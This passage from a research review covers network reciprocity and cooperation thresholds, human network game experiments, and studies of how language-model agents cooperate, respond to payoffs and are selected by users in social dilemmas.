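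When all players have k neighbours, t₁ is N − 1, t₂ is N − 2 and t₃ is N + N/k − 3. These values give the finite-population formula again. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses the same approach for games whose payoffs change over time.

A star, in which one hub is linked to many players who have no other neighbours, never favours cooperation. When the hub's place is empty, the outer players compete for it. They all received the same help from the hub, so the defectors among them have the advantage because they gave up nothing to help. When an outer place is empty, the hub fills it without competition.

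Adding one link between the hubs of two large stars makes cooperation possible by reducing the threshold to 2.5. A cooperating hub surrounded by cooperators can then compete for the other hub's place, and it earns more than the players around a defecting hub.

Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million randomly generated networks of 100 to 150 players. In 29% of them, no value of b/c could favour cooperation. In the rest, the threshold was always higher than the average number of neighbours, so using that average in place of k would usually make cooperation look easier than it is. Even two networks with the same list of neighbour counts can have different thresholds.

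Hubs looked much more helpful in earlier work by Santos and Pacheco, which found that networks with hubs greatly improve the survival of cooperation when selection is strong (described in Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006, *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*). The two results differ in selection strength and probably also in how payoffs are counted. Allen and colleagues' main model averages a player's payoff over its neighbours, which removes a hub's advantage of having more partners. Cardillo and Masuda found that averaging payoffs this way removed most of the effect of hubs in their simulations. For AI agents, it would therefore matter whether users copy the assistant with the highest total earnings or the one that earns most per deal.

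The threshold also depends on how often hubs change their behaviour. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, simulated networks of about 100 players with an average of six neighbours. When all players updated their behaviour equally often, the network with hubs had the highest threshold of the four types tested, and a regular grid had the lowest. When each player's update rate was inversely proportional to its number of neighbours, the order reversed, and the threshold for the network with hubs fell below six.

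A hub that rarely updates stays cooperative long enough to convert its neighbours, and their cooperation then raises its payoff. If hubs update more often than others, they soon copy one of their many defecting neighbours and the cooperative cluster breaks up. Meng and colleagues also developed an algorithm that searches for the update rates that give the lowest threshold on a given network. People have little control over how often others reconsider their behaviour, but a company that runs many agents can decide when to update each one.

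### Frequent partners and separate networks

Counting neighbours can be misleading when players interact with some of them much more than others. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, studied networks where everyone spends the same total time interacting but may divide it unevenly. They replaced k with an "effective degree". A player's effective number of neighbours is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of time it spends with each neighbour. The network's effective degree is a weighted average of these numbers, with the smallest weighted most.

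For example, ten agents that all deal with one another equally often have k = 9 and no threshold. If they instead form five pairs, and each agent deals with its partner ten times as often as with any of the other eight, it spends 10/18 of its time with its partner and 1/18 with each of the others. The squares of these shares add up to one third, so the effective degree is 3. Putting 3 into the finite-population formula in place of k gives a threshold of 6. If partners deal with each other twenty times as often, the threshold falls to 2.5.

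Cooperation can still succeed in these networks when they have hubs, if most players concentrate on a few partners. In one 30-player network with hubs, the average number of neighbours was 5.6 but the effective degree was only about 2.5.

The example of the five pairs assumes that agents also copy their main partner most often, which may not be true of AI agents. A purchasing agent deals with suppliers and other buyers, while its user may get ideas from colleagues whose agents it never meets. Allen and Nowak cover this case with two networks, one for playing and one for copying. On large, symmetric networks with death-birth updating, the threshold is the number of neighbours a player deals with, multiplied by the number it copies from, and divided by the number in both groups. If each player deals with four others and copies from four, and two are in both groups, b/c must exceed 8. If the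 groups don't overlap, cooperation is never favoured, because cooperators don't help the players they copy from.

### Stag hunts and snowdrift games

For games other than the donation game, the network's effect can be expressed as a single number, σ. With R, S, T and P as before, weak selection favours cooperation if

σR + S > T + σP.

Here "favours" means that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1. In a large network where each player has k neighbours and updating is death-birth, Allen and Nowak's results give σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), so with four neighbours σ is 5/3. A higher σ gives more weight to R and P, the payoffs when both players make the same choice, because clustering makes such meetings more common.

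The purchasing agents have R = 5, S = 0, T = 4.5 and P = 1, which gave a tipping point of two thirds. In a well-mixed population, the left side is 5 and the right side is 5.5, so selection favours keeping quotes private. With four neighbours each, the left side is 8.3 and the right side is 6.2, so selection favours sharing them. Under pairwise comparison or birth-death updating, however, σ is (N − 2)/N, as in a well-mixed population, so the network makes no difference.

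Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that a network can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game. Hauert's tutorial on EvoLudo uses the payoffs R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r is the ratio of cost to benefit. By the formula for x*, a share of 1 − r cooperates in a well-mixed population, so a fifth of the players should cooperate when r is 0.8. On a grid, the share of cooperators is below 1 − r at many values of r, and cooperators die out when r is high enough.

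The shape of the clusters causes this. Because a player does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours, clusters of cooperators grow in thin branches instead of the compact blocks seen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defectors then move into the gaps, leaving only a skeleton of cooperators. According to the tutorial, this happens on square, triangular and hexagonal grids, whether players update their strategies simultaneously or one at a time.

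The same kind of network that reduces cooperation under Hauert and Doebeli's update rule, in which players only copy neighbours who earn more than they do, can increase it under another rule. With death-birth updating, weak selection and four neighbours, the condition above favours cooperation in this game whenever r is below 5/6, compared with 1/2 in a well-mixed population. Restricting which agents meet in a snowdrift game is therefore a risky way to encourage cooperation unless their update rule is known.

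### When players can change their partners

All of these thresholds assume a fixed network. Santos and colleagues let 1,000 players change both their behaviour and their links. Players wanted to keep links to cooperators and drop links to defectors. When a cooperator and a defector disagreed over their link, the one with the higher total payoff was more likely to get its way. A player that dropped a link to a defector replaced it with a link to one of that defector's other neighbours, so the average number of links per player stayed the same.

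On a fixed network with 30 links per player, the b/c > k rule would require b/c above 30. In these simulations, cooperators eliminated defectors at a b/c of only 2 if players adjusted their links at least about four times as fast as they changed their behaviour. When links changed slowly, defectors won. Players with more links had to adjust them faster because they had more bad links to replace.

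Many AI agents could choose their counterparties this way, and much faster than their developers retrain them. For those agents, the number of neighbours may matter less than how quickly an agent can leave a defector and find a better partner. But Santos and colleagues' players always knew which neighbours were defectors. A defector that its partners mistake for a cooperator would keep its links and keep receiving their help.

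## Checking the theory against experiments with people

The thresholds in the previous section assume that players copy neighbours with higher payoffs. To test whether people do this, researchers have paid them to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games on networks. Players usually sit at computers and don't know who their neighbours are. In each round they make one choice, which applies to all their neighbours, and then see what those neighbours did. Many experiments compare fixed neighbours with a control in which everyone gets new neighbours every round. Clusters of cooperators can last only if neighbours are fixed, so the theory predicts more cooperation with fixed neighbours than in the control.

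### Networks that made little difference

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 German students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played on a four-by-four grid that wrapped around at the edges, so everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. When only one cooperated, the cooperator got nothing and the defector got €0.40. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, while those in the other ten had new neighbours each round. About 70% of players cooperated at the start under both conditions. Cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between the two conditions.

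For *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues copied Nowak and May's simulation as closely as they could, with 169 students on a 13-by-13 grid. Each student had eight neighbours and earned 7 cents from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 cents for defecting on a cooperator, and nothing from a defector. More than half cooperated at first, but within about 25 rounds cooperation had fallen to a low, steady level. It stayed near 20% when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours every round. When they went back to keeping the same neighbours, it restarted at 32% and soon fell back. When they simulated players who copy their best-paid neighbour on the same grid, cooperation ended at either zero or nearly 100%, not at the low level they saw in people.

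In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2010), groups of 24 people played ten rounds of a public goods game on one of five networks, ranging from four separate groups of six to a random network. Each round, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied each contribution and divided it equally between the contributor and their five neighbours, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor with fewer points. Average contributions did not differ significantly between the networks.

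The largest of these experiments, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012), tested the prediction that hubs help cooperation. The researchers recruited 1,229 final-year students from 42 Spanish schools. They placed 625 on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on an irregular network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, and two defectors earned 0. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator 0.

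On both networks, cooperation started at about 60%, dropped quickly to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30% over 51 rounds. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, which repeats the experiment with language models, gives the average as 37% on the grid and 41% on the irregular network. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute this small gap to a difference in the first rounds. They found no significant relationship between how many neighbours people had and how often they cooperated, although the network had too few highly connected people to measure their behaviour precisely.

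The averages were lower with reshuffled neighbours, at 0.29 and 0.32. This is weak evidence that fixed neighbours helped, because the same students played the reshuffled rounds second, after many had learned to defect.

### What people respond to

The usual explanation is that people mostly don't copy better-paid neighbours. They respond to how many of their neighbours cooperated and to their own last move. Grujić and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation. Lines that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted to their data from the grid give these chances of cooperating in the next round:

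| Neighbours who cooperated in the last round | Player had cooperated | Player had defected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 35% |
| All | 58% | 20% |

People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if their neighbours had too. People who had just defected were less likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators, as if exploiting them. The students could see their neighbours' earnings, but the payoff differences did not help predict their next move.

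This pattern can explain why the network made so little difference. If a share x of the population cooperates and each player's neighbours are a typical sample of it, the fitted lines predict that the share in the next round will be

x(0.457 + 0.122x) + (1 − x)(0.350 − 0.149x).

Starting from 60%, cooperation falls to 42%, then 38%, and settles at 37%. This is close to the observed average, as expected, because the lines come from the same data. The formula does not include payoffs or the number of neighbours, so changing the network would not change the result. It also has no tipping point. Even if everyone cooperated in one round, only 58% would do so in the next.

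Before the large experiment, Gracia-Lázaro and others published a model in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) that led to the same conclusion. In a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. The model does not predict the slow decline in cooperation in the later rounds. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues think this happened because some conditional cooperators gave up and became defectors.

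The averages also hide large differences between people. In the last part of the experiment by Grujić and colleagues, 69 of the 169 players always or mostly defected whatever their neighbours did, and only nine cooperated as consistently. The other 91 were conditional cooperators. Such a mixture makes a player's last move seem to affect the next one more than it does, because anyone who has just cooperated is more likely to be a habitual cooperator. But Grujić and colleagues found the same pattern among the conditional cooperators alone, so the mixture does not fully explain it.

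Studies disagree somewhat about whether people ignore payoffs. Grujić and colleagues found that over 70% of moves matched what a player copying its best-paid neighbour would have done, but this was not significantly higher than the figure they got after randomly rearranging the players' positions in the data. With only two options, many moves match by chance. Traulsen and colleagues, however, found that players were more likely to switch the further their earnings fell below those of a neighbour who had made the opposite choice.

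Traulsen and colleagues instead blame how often players switched strategies in ways that copying a neighbour can't explain. Cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated still switched to defection 28% of the time, and defectors whose neighbours had all defected switched to cooperation 25% of the time. In simulations with this much random switching, cooperation reached almost the same level whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled, even though players otherwise copied their best-paid neighbour.

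A third possibility is that people judge their last move by their own payoff. In aspiration learning, players repeat a move that earned more than they hoped and tend to abandon one that earned less. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* proposes this as an alternative to copying, and its simulated results also barely depended on the network.

### Stable cooperation on a ring

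Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had failed because most used a b/c below the number of neighbours. They put people on a ring with two, four or six neighbours each. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, so b/c was 2, 4 or 6.

In the laboratory, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with a b/c of 6 and two neighbours each, in groups of about eight. Cooperation stayed high when the neighbours were fixed and declined when they changed every round. The researchers then recruited 1,163 people online and tried all nine combinations of b/c and k, in groups of about 24. These games lasted 15 rounds, but the players did not know when the game would end. Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game when b/c was larger than k, and kept falling otherwise.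 It also fell when b/c was larger than k but the neighbours changed every round.

Whether b/c exceeded k still made a difference after the researchers adjusted for b/c itself, which suggests that people weren't simply cooperating more because cooperation was worth more. Clusters of cooperators formed only when b/c was larger than k, as the theory predicts. In those games, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

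The network seems to have worked mainly by keeping cooperators from switching to defection. When b/c was larger than k, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other games. Defectors surrounded by defectors started cooperating about equally often in both cases (17.4% and 15.7%). Overall cooperation levelled off after an initial decline, and cooperators did not take over.

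### How far the results can be reconciled

Some of these games have no single b/c, but the condition σR + S > T + σP from the previous section gives an equivalent. With payoffs of 7, 0, 10 and 0, selection favours cooperation on a large network if k is below 5.67. This allows a comparison of all five experiments, using the values that Rand and colleagues give:

| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours (k) | Did cooperation hold steady? |
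|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.67 | 4 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, irregular network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | No |
| Rand and colleagues, b/c above k | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, b/c equal to k or below | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | No |

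The theory predicts the first three failures. The prediction is clearer for Traulsen and colleagues' groups of 16 under the exact formula for small populations, because b/c would have had to exceed 7. For a ring of 24, the same formula gives thresholds of 2.2, 5.5 and 11 for two, four and six neighbours, which correctly separate the online games where cooperation held steady from those where it didn't. Suri and Watts also did not show players what their neighbours earned, so players could not have copied the best-paid neighbour.

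The irregular network in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment is a less certain case than the table suggests. Its average of 3.13 neighbours does not show that it met the condition, because in Allen and colleagues' calculations for irregular networks the threshold was always higher than the average number of neighbours.

The grid is harder to explain, because it met the condition easily and cooperation still fell. Rand and colleagues point out that the experiment ran only once on each network. Since players influence one another, 625 people on one grid provide only one independent observation. They also suggest that school students may have experimented more than older players, which would have broken up the clusters. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that cooperation would have survived in a repeat.

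It is also unclear why the rule b/c > k worked on the ring, because Rand and colleagues did not show that people copied better-paid neighbours. They suggest that people may instead cooperate as long as they don't lose by it. When b/c > k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the whole cost of cooperating, so such people would behave as the rule predicts without copying anyone. But on Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' grid, cooperators could never earn less than zero, so if this explanation were right, cooperation should have been stable there too.

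Differences in payoffs therefore account for most, but not all, of the disagreement between the experiments. People on small rings have sustained cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) exceeded the number of neighbors (k), but this condition does not reliably predict cooperation on larger networks or among players whose update rule is unknown.

### Cooperation passing from person to person

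People may also spread cooperation by example, even if they ignore payoffs. Fowler and Christakis (2009), in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks*, looked for this in data from an earlier public goods experiment with 240 people. Participants played six rounds in groups of four and never played with the same person twice, so they could not reward or punish anyone for past behaviour by giving more or less. Each had 20 units per round, and every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four members.

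For each extra unit that one person gave, each other member of the group gave 0.19 units more in the next round, when they played with a different group. The people they met there gave 0.07 units more in the round after that, although they had never met the first person. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, the effect spread one step further, to the people whom those players met next.

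Fowler and Christakis estimate that one extra unit given in the first round led others to give three more units by the end. Of these, 1.8 came from the three original group members and 1.2 from the nine people those members met later. The total includes only statistically significant effects, and it depends on everyone meeting three new people each round.

Uncooperative behaviour spread in the same way, so each unit withheld also reduced what others gave later. Contributions in the basic game declined overall, so this influence was not enough to sustain cooperation, let alone convert the group.

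Suri and Watts tested the idea more directly by planting artificial players who always contributed everything or nothing. People gave more when their neighbours gave a lot and less when their neighbours gave little, and the two effects were about equally strong. The positive effect reached only the planted players' direct neighbours. Suri and Watts had expected influence to spread less easily in these games than in coordination games, where players gain by matching their neighbours. Their experiment isn't directly comparable with Fowler and Christakis', because their players kept the same neighbours throughout, while Fowler and Christakis' participants kept meeting strangers.

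### When people can choose their partners

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) let players cut links and form new ones. With a b/c of 2 and an average of 3.25 neighbours, the b/c > k rule predicts that cooperation will fail on a fixed network, and it did. It also failed when players could rarely change their links. When players could change links often, cooperation stayed high, because they dropped defectors and linked to cooperators. In simulations by Santos and colleagues, also at a b/c of 2, cooperation had likewise depended on how fast links changed.

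In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation started at about 70%. By round 15 it had dropped to 43% on fixed networks, but only to 57% when players received random recommendations about which links to change.

Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours when links were relatively fixed, but only selfishness spread when links changed often. In the changing networks, people were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, perhaps to avoid losing links. Making it easy to leave a defector may therefore increase cooperation more than adding cooperators for others to imitate.

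### What to measure in a new population

It is worth measuring how members of a new population respond before applying a threshold to them. The record of each decision should include the player's last action, how many neighbours cooperated and what each neighbour earned. With four neighbours, there are ten combinations of the player's last action and the number of cooperating neighbours. An experimenter can then calculate how often players cooperate next after each combination, separately for each player if there is enough data, so that a few habitual defectors don't distort the result.

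The effect of neighbours' earnings is harder to isolate, because defectors usually earn more than cooperators with the same neighbours. One way is to compare players who made the same last move and saw the same number of neighbours cooperate. For example, among players who have just defected and seen two of their four neighbours cooperate, some had a cooperator as their best-paid neighbour and others had a defector. If the first group is more likely to cooperate next, its members are probably responding to earnings. Randomly rearranging the players' positions in the data, as Grujić and colleagues did, shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. A stronger test is to show some players their neighbours' earnings and hide them from others.

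If earnings clearly affect players' choices, the thresholds in the previous section may apply, as long as the players' update rule resembles death-birth or imitation updating and random switching is rare. If only neighbours' actions and the player's own last move matter, those thresholds don't apply, but the measured chances of cooperating can be used in a next-round calculation like the one for the Spanish students. This will also show whether there is a tipping point. For example, if each player has five neighbours and cooperates 90% of the time after most of them cooperated, and 10% of the time otherwise, the tipping point would be at one half.

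## Finding out how AI agents change their behaviour

The people in these experiments changed only their own behaviour. An AI agent's behaviour can also change because someone edits or replaces the agent. There are three main routes:

| Route | What changes | What drives the change | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent responds within a task | Its next action, while its model and instructions stay the same | What it reads about other agents' actions and results | Seconds to minutes |
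| A developer re-instructs or retrains it | The instructions or the model behind every copy | The developer's goals, tests and customer complaints | Minutes for an instruction, usually weeks or months for a new model |
| Users replace it with another agent | Which agents are in use | Users' impressions of which agents do better | Unknown, because it depends on how often users compare and switch |

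When users replace agents, the process most resembles copying those with higher payoffs. Agents respond much faster within a task, but those responses follow payoffs less reliably. Developers' changes follow payoffs only if the developers decide they should.

### What agents do with information about their neighbours

Language-model agents can influence one another without copying strategies. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), rule-based agents copy strategies with higher payoffs, while language-model agents propose norms in words, vote on them and read the winning norm before later decisions. The behaviour that spreads then depends on the model, the prompt and the vote as well as on payoffs.

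Agents may not use payoffs even when they can see them. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, put 16 copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on networks where each had three neighbours. The agents searched a hidden landscape for high payoffs over 15 rounds, with instructions to maximise their own total. Before each choice, they read where their neighbours had searched and what those neighbours had earned. Their copying depended largely on where neighbours had searched rather than on what they had earned.

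*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) reports behaviour closer to copying better-paid peers. Ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds, and before each choice an agent could look up one peer's last choice and its payoff. With GPT-OSS-20B, the copied option was better than any the agent had found by itself in 93% of comparable cases. But in this task, an option's average payoff did not depend on what other agents chose. In a donation game, the best-paid neighbour is often a defector, and the experiment does not show whether agents would copy defection too.

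Researchers can test for payoff copying more directly in agents than in people. In He and colleagues' experiment, every round was a separate call to the model, and the prompt contained everything the agent knew about the game so far. An experimenter can take a prompt from the logs, swap the earnings of a cooperating and a defecting neighbour, and run both versions a few hundred times. The swapped earnings must be possible under the game's rules. If the agent cooperates equally often in both versions, the network thresholds probably don't describe how it responds within a task.

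### Language models in the human network experiment

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* repeats Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment with the same networks and payoffs, so its agents can be compared closely with people. Each agent read what its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round. The researchers named the two options after colours to make the models less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma.

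They first tried nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the grid of 625 players. Cooperation differed markedly between models and was highest with Qwen3 32B. Llama 4 came closest to the human results, so the researchers used it for the remaining tests. Its similarity to people is therefore partly a result of choosing the best match out of nine. The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

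| | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Irregular network, fixed neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Grid, reshuffled neighbours | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Irregular network, reshuffled neighbours | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

If agents copied better-paid neighbours, cooperation should have been higher with fixed neighbours. It was 5 points higher on the grid but 5 points lower on the irregular network.

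The agents also varied less than people did in how often they cooperated, although the difference was small on the irregular network with fixed neighbours. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the standard deviation of the agents' cooperation rates was 7 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced about 6 points if every agent had a 29% probability of cooperating in each of 51 rounds. The agents on this grid therefore included few of the habitual cooperators and defectors found among people.

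The agents also followed different decision rules from people. On the grid, agents that had just cooperated did so again at rates that differed from those of people in the same position by an average of 39 percentage points. After defecting, the gap was 22 points, and agents cooperated more when more of their neighbours cooperated, whereas people cooperated less. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random narrowed these gaps but did not eliminate them.

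Two populations with similar averages could therefore react very differently to added cooperators. A next-round calculation like the one for the Spanish students requires response rates measured in the agents themselves.

### What cooperative hubs did

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, reports that a few agents had a large effect on a whole network. Fifty agents running the small model Llama 3.2 3B played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a network with hubs, choosing a separate action for each neighbour. Each had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, a popular classification. Qiu then assigned a personality to the five agents with the most neighbours and measured the share of links on which both agents cooperated:

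- With a sociable type whose description included valuing "harmony and cooperation", the average was 67.5%.
- With random personalities throughout, it was 43.8%.
- With a commanding, goal-driven type, it was 28.0%.

Part of this difference arose because the hubs themselves played differently. In a network of this kind, the five best-connected agents would typically be on 40–50% of the links. In Qiu's two-player games, agents cooperated 49% of the time on average. If the hubs' partners did the same, switching the hubs from never cooperating to always cooperating would add at most about 25 points, which is less than the observed difference of 39.5.

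The rest suggests that other agents responded to the hubs. Each agent's prompt included the share of its neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. When Qiu removed this information in a related test, cooperation fell from 37–48% to about 24%. The prompts also gave each partner's personality type, so agents may have reacted to the hubs' labels as well as to their actions.

But there is no evidence that the hubs made lasting converts. All agents kept their assigned personalities, and an agent could cooperate with a hub while defecting on everyone else. Qiu does not report a separate cooperation rate for links between ordinary agents, which would show how far the effect spread, and does not test what happens when cooperative hubs leave. The agents are also unlikely to have been copying neighbours who earned more, because the prompts did not include neighbours' total earnings.

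The size of the benefit is also uncertain. On another randomly generated network, cooperative hubs raised the rate only from 49.2% to 54.8%, while the commanding type lowered it to 27.5%.

### Agents that barely respond to the stakes

Some agents hardly adjust to payoffs. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five commercial models. Six players started with 40 units each. Over ten rounds, each player repeatedly chose whether to give nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common fund. Players kept their remaining units if the group's contributions met a target of 120. Otherwise, they all lost them with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

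An equal share of the target is 20 units each. A group does better by reaching the target only if the risk of loss is above 50%. At zero risk, every unit contributed is wasted. The models' average contributions were:

| Model | No risk, standard prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
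| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

"Goal stated" means the prompt used neutral wording and told the model that only its own final payoff mattered. Under the standard prompt, every model except Grok contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. When people played by these rules in an earlier study, half of the groups met the target at 90% risk, and none did at 10%. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

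The models' answers to questions poorly predicted how they played. When asked in separate calls, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which choice paid more at a given risk, but their contributions barely changed with the risk.

The models responded more to their partners than to the level of risk. When scripted partners always gave the same amount, that amount explained 69–92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. These responses were often unprofitable. When none of the partners contributed, Qwen3 and Grok each put in another 11 or 12 units on average after the target could no longer be reached.

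An agent like this may keep cooperating among defectors, much as a committed cooperator does. It is also unlikely to start cooperating just because cooperation has become more valuable.

### When a developer makes the change

One sentence from a developer can change agents' behaviour more than the network does. In Huynh and colleagues' game, stating the goal reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk to 0.3 units, from 18.0 under neutral wording. When He and colleagues added a sentence telling agents to pick their first location at random, the group's payoff rose by more than three times the estimated difference across the eight networks they tested.

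Re-instructing or retraining an agent resembles copying neighbours with higher payoffs only if the developer tries several versions and keeps whichever earns most. Even then, the developer can give the new version to every copy of the agent at once, so clusters of cooperators give no protection. Knowing how the developer decides which version to keep is more useful for predicting what it will do than knowing k, the average number of neighbours.

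### When users replace their agents

Replacing agents can change how a population behaves even if no individual agent responds to incentives. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic questions to earn simulated money. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable agents. No agent knew the payment rule or that it could go bankrupt. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers, and fell from 37% to 10% in a market that charged agents for the amount of text they produced.

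When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random instead, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but the process of rewriting instructions may favour careful ones. A similar bias could make cooperation spread or disappear for reasons unrelated to payoffs. Pilgrim and colleagues note that Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 study of cooperation across generations of agents could not rule this out.

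*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulates users replacing their AI assistants, which play games that test cooperation. Each of 512 users has an assistant with one of three models and either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction. After each set of games, each user compares results with another user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and instruction. In a public goods game with groups of four, 40% of users had collective assistants at the end. With groups of 64, only 11% did, and the players got 4% of the possible gain from cooperation.

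In the public goods game, contributions are doubled and divided equally, so a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more by chance in their mix of cooperative and selfish users, and users in a mostly cooperative group can earn more than selfish users in other groups.

The simulation does not predict how fast this would happen in practice, and it leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Payoffs have only a mild effect on each decision. A user with the worst possible result copies one with the best possible result 73% of the time, and a user with the best result copies one with the worst 27% of the time. The simulations ran for 2,000 rounds of imitation, which would take more than 160 years if users reconsidered once a month, although the population might settle much sooner.

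Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection among their five models, using payoffs from games in which two models played together. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, selection favoured Qwen3, which contributed least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed almost exactly its fair share. Population size matters because whoever contributes less always earns more than the others in their group, but in a larger population most comparisons are with members of other groups, so how well each group does matters more.

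Selection can also favour cooperation when agents meet in pairs and remember what happened. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,000 rounds per match. He then simulated populations of 12 in which more successful types replaced less successful ones, running each condition 500 times. With the basic prompt, aggressive agents took over in this percentage of runs:

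| Model | Equal start | Equal start, 10% errors | Eight of 12 aggressive | Eight of 12 aggressive, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Expected by chance | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

The average payoffs explain why aggression did so badly when there were no errors. For Claude's strategies, R = 2.98, T = 1.89, S = 1.89 and P = 1.00. Cooperating earns a higher payoff against either type of partner, so over a whole match this is a harmony game with no tipping point. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its strategies for a story about a real-world situation, the payoffs were R = 2.57, T = 1.80, S = 0.99 and P = 1.29. Leaving the neutral agents aside, that is a stag hunt with a tipping point at 28%. Aggressive agents then took over in 65% of runs when they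 started as the majority, close to the 67% expected by chance.

These results come from one set of strategies per model and prompt. Each model also coded its own strategies, so differences between models may partly reflect coding ability. Still, the results suggest why selection had opposite effects in the two simulations. An agent that meets one partner repeatedly can stop helping a defector, but an agent in an anonymous group of 64 can do so only by withdrawing help from everyone else too.

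None of these simulations places agents on a network. If agents do meet on one, the threshold of k would apply only under two conditions. Users would have to compare several acquaintances, as in death-birth updating, and the people they copy would have to be those whose agents interact with their own. Users who all choose from the same public ranking don't meet the second condition.

### Copies of one model are not independent players

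The thresholds and tipping points also assume that players decide separately, and copies of one model often don't. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes several examples in its report *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, 18 gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which greatly reduced their rewards. The report doesn't give the number of agents or runs for the second result.

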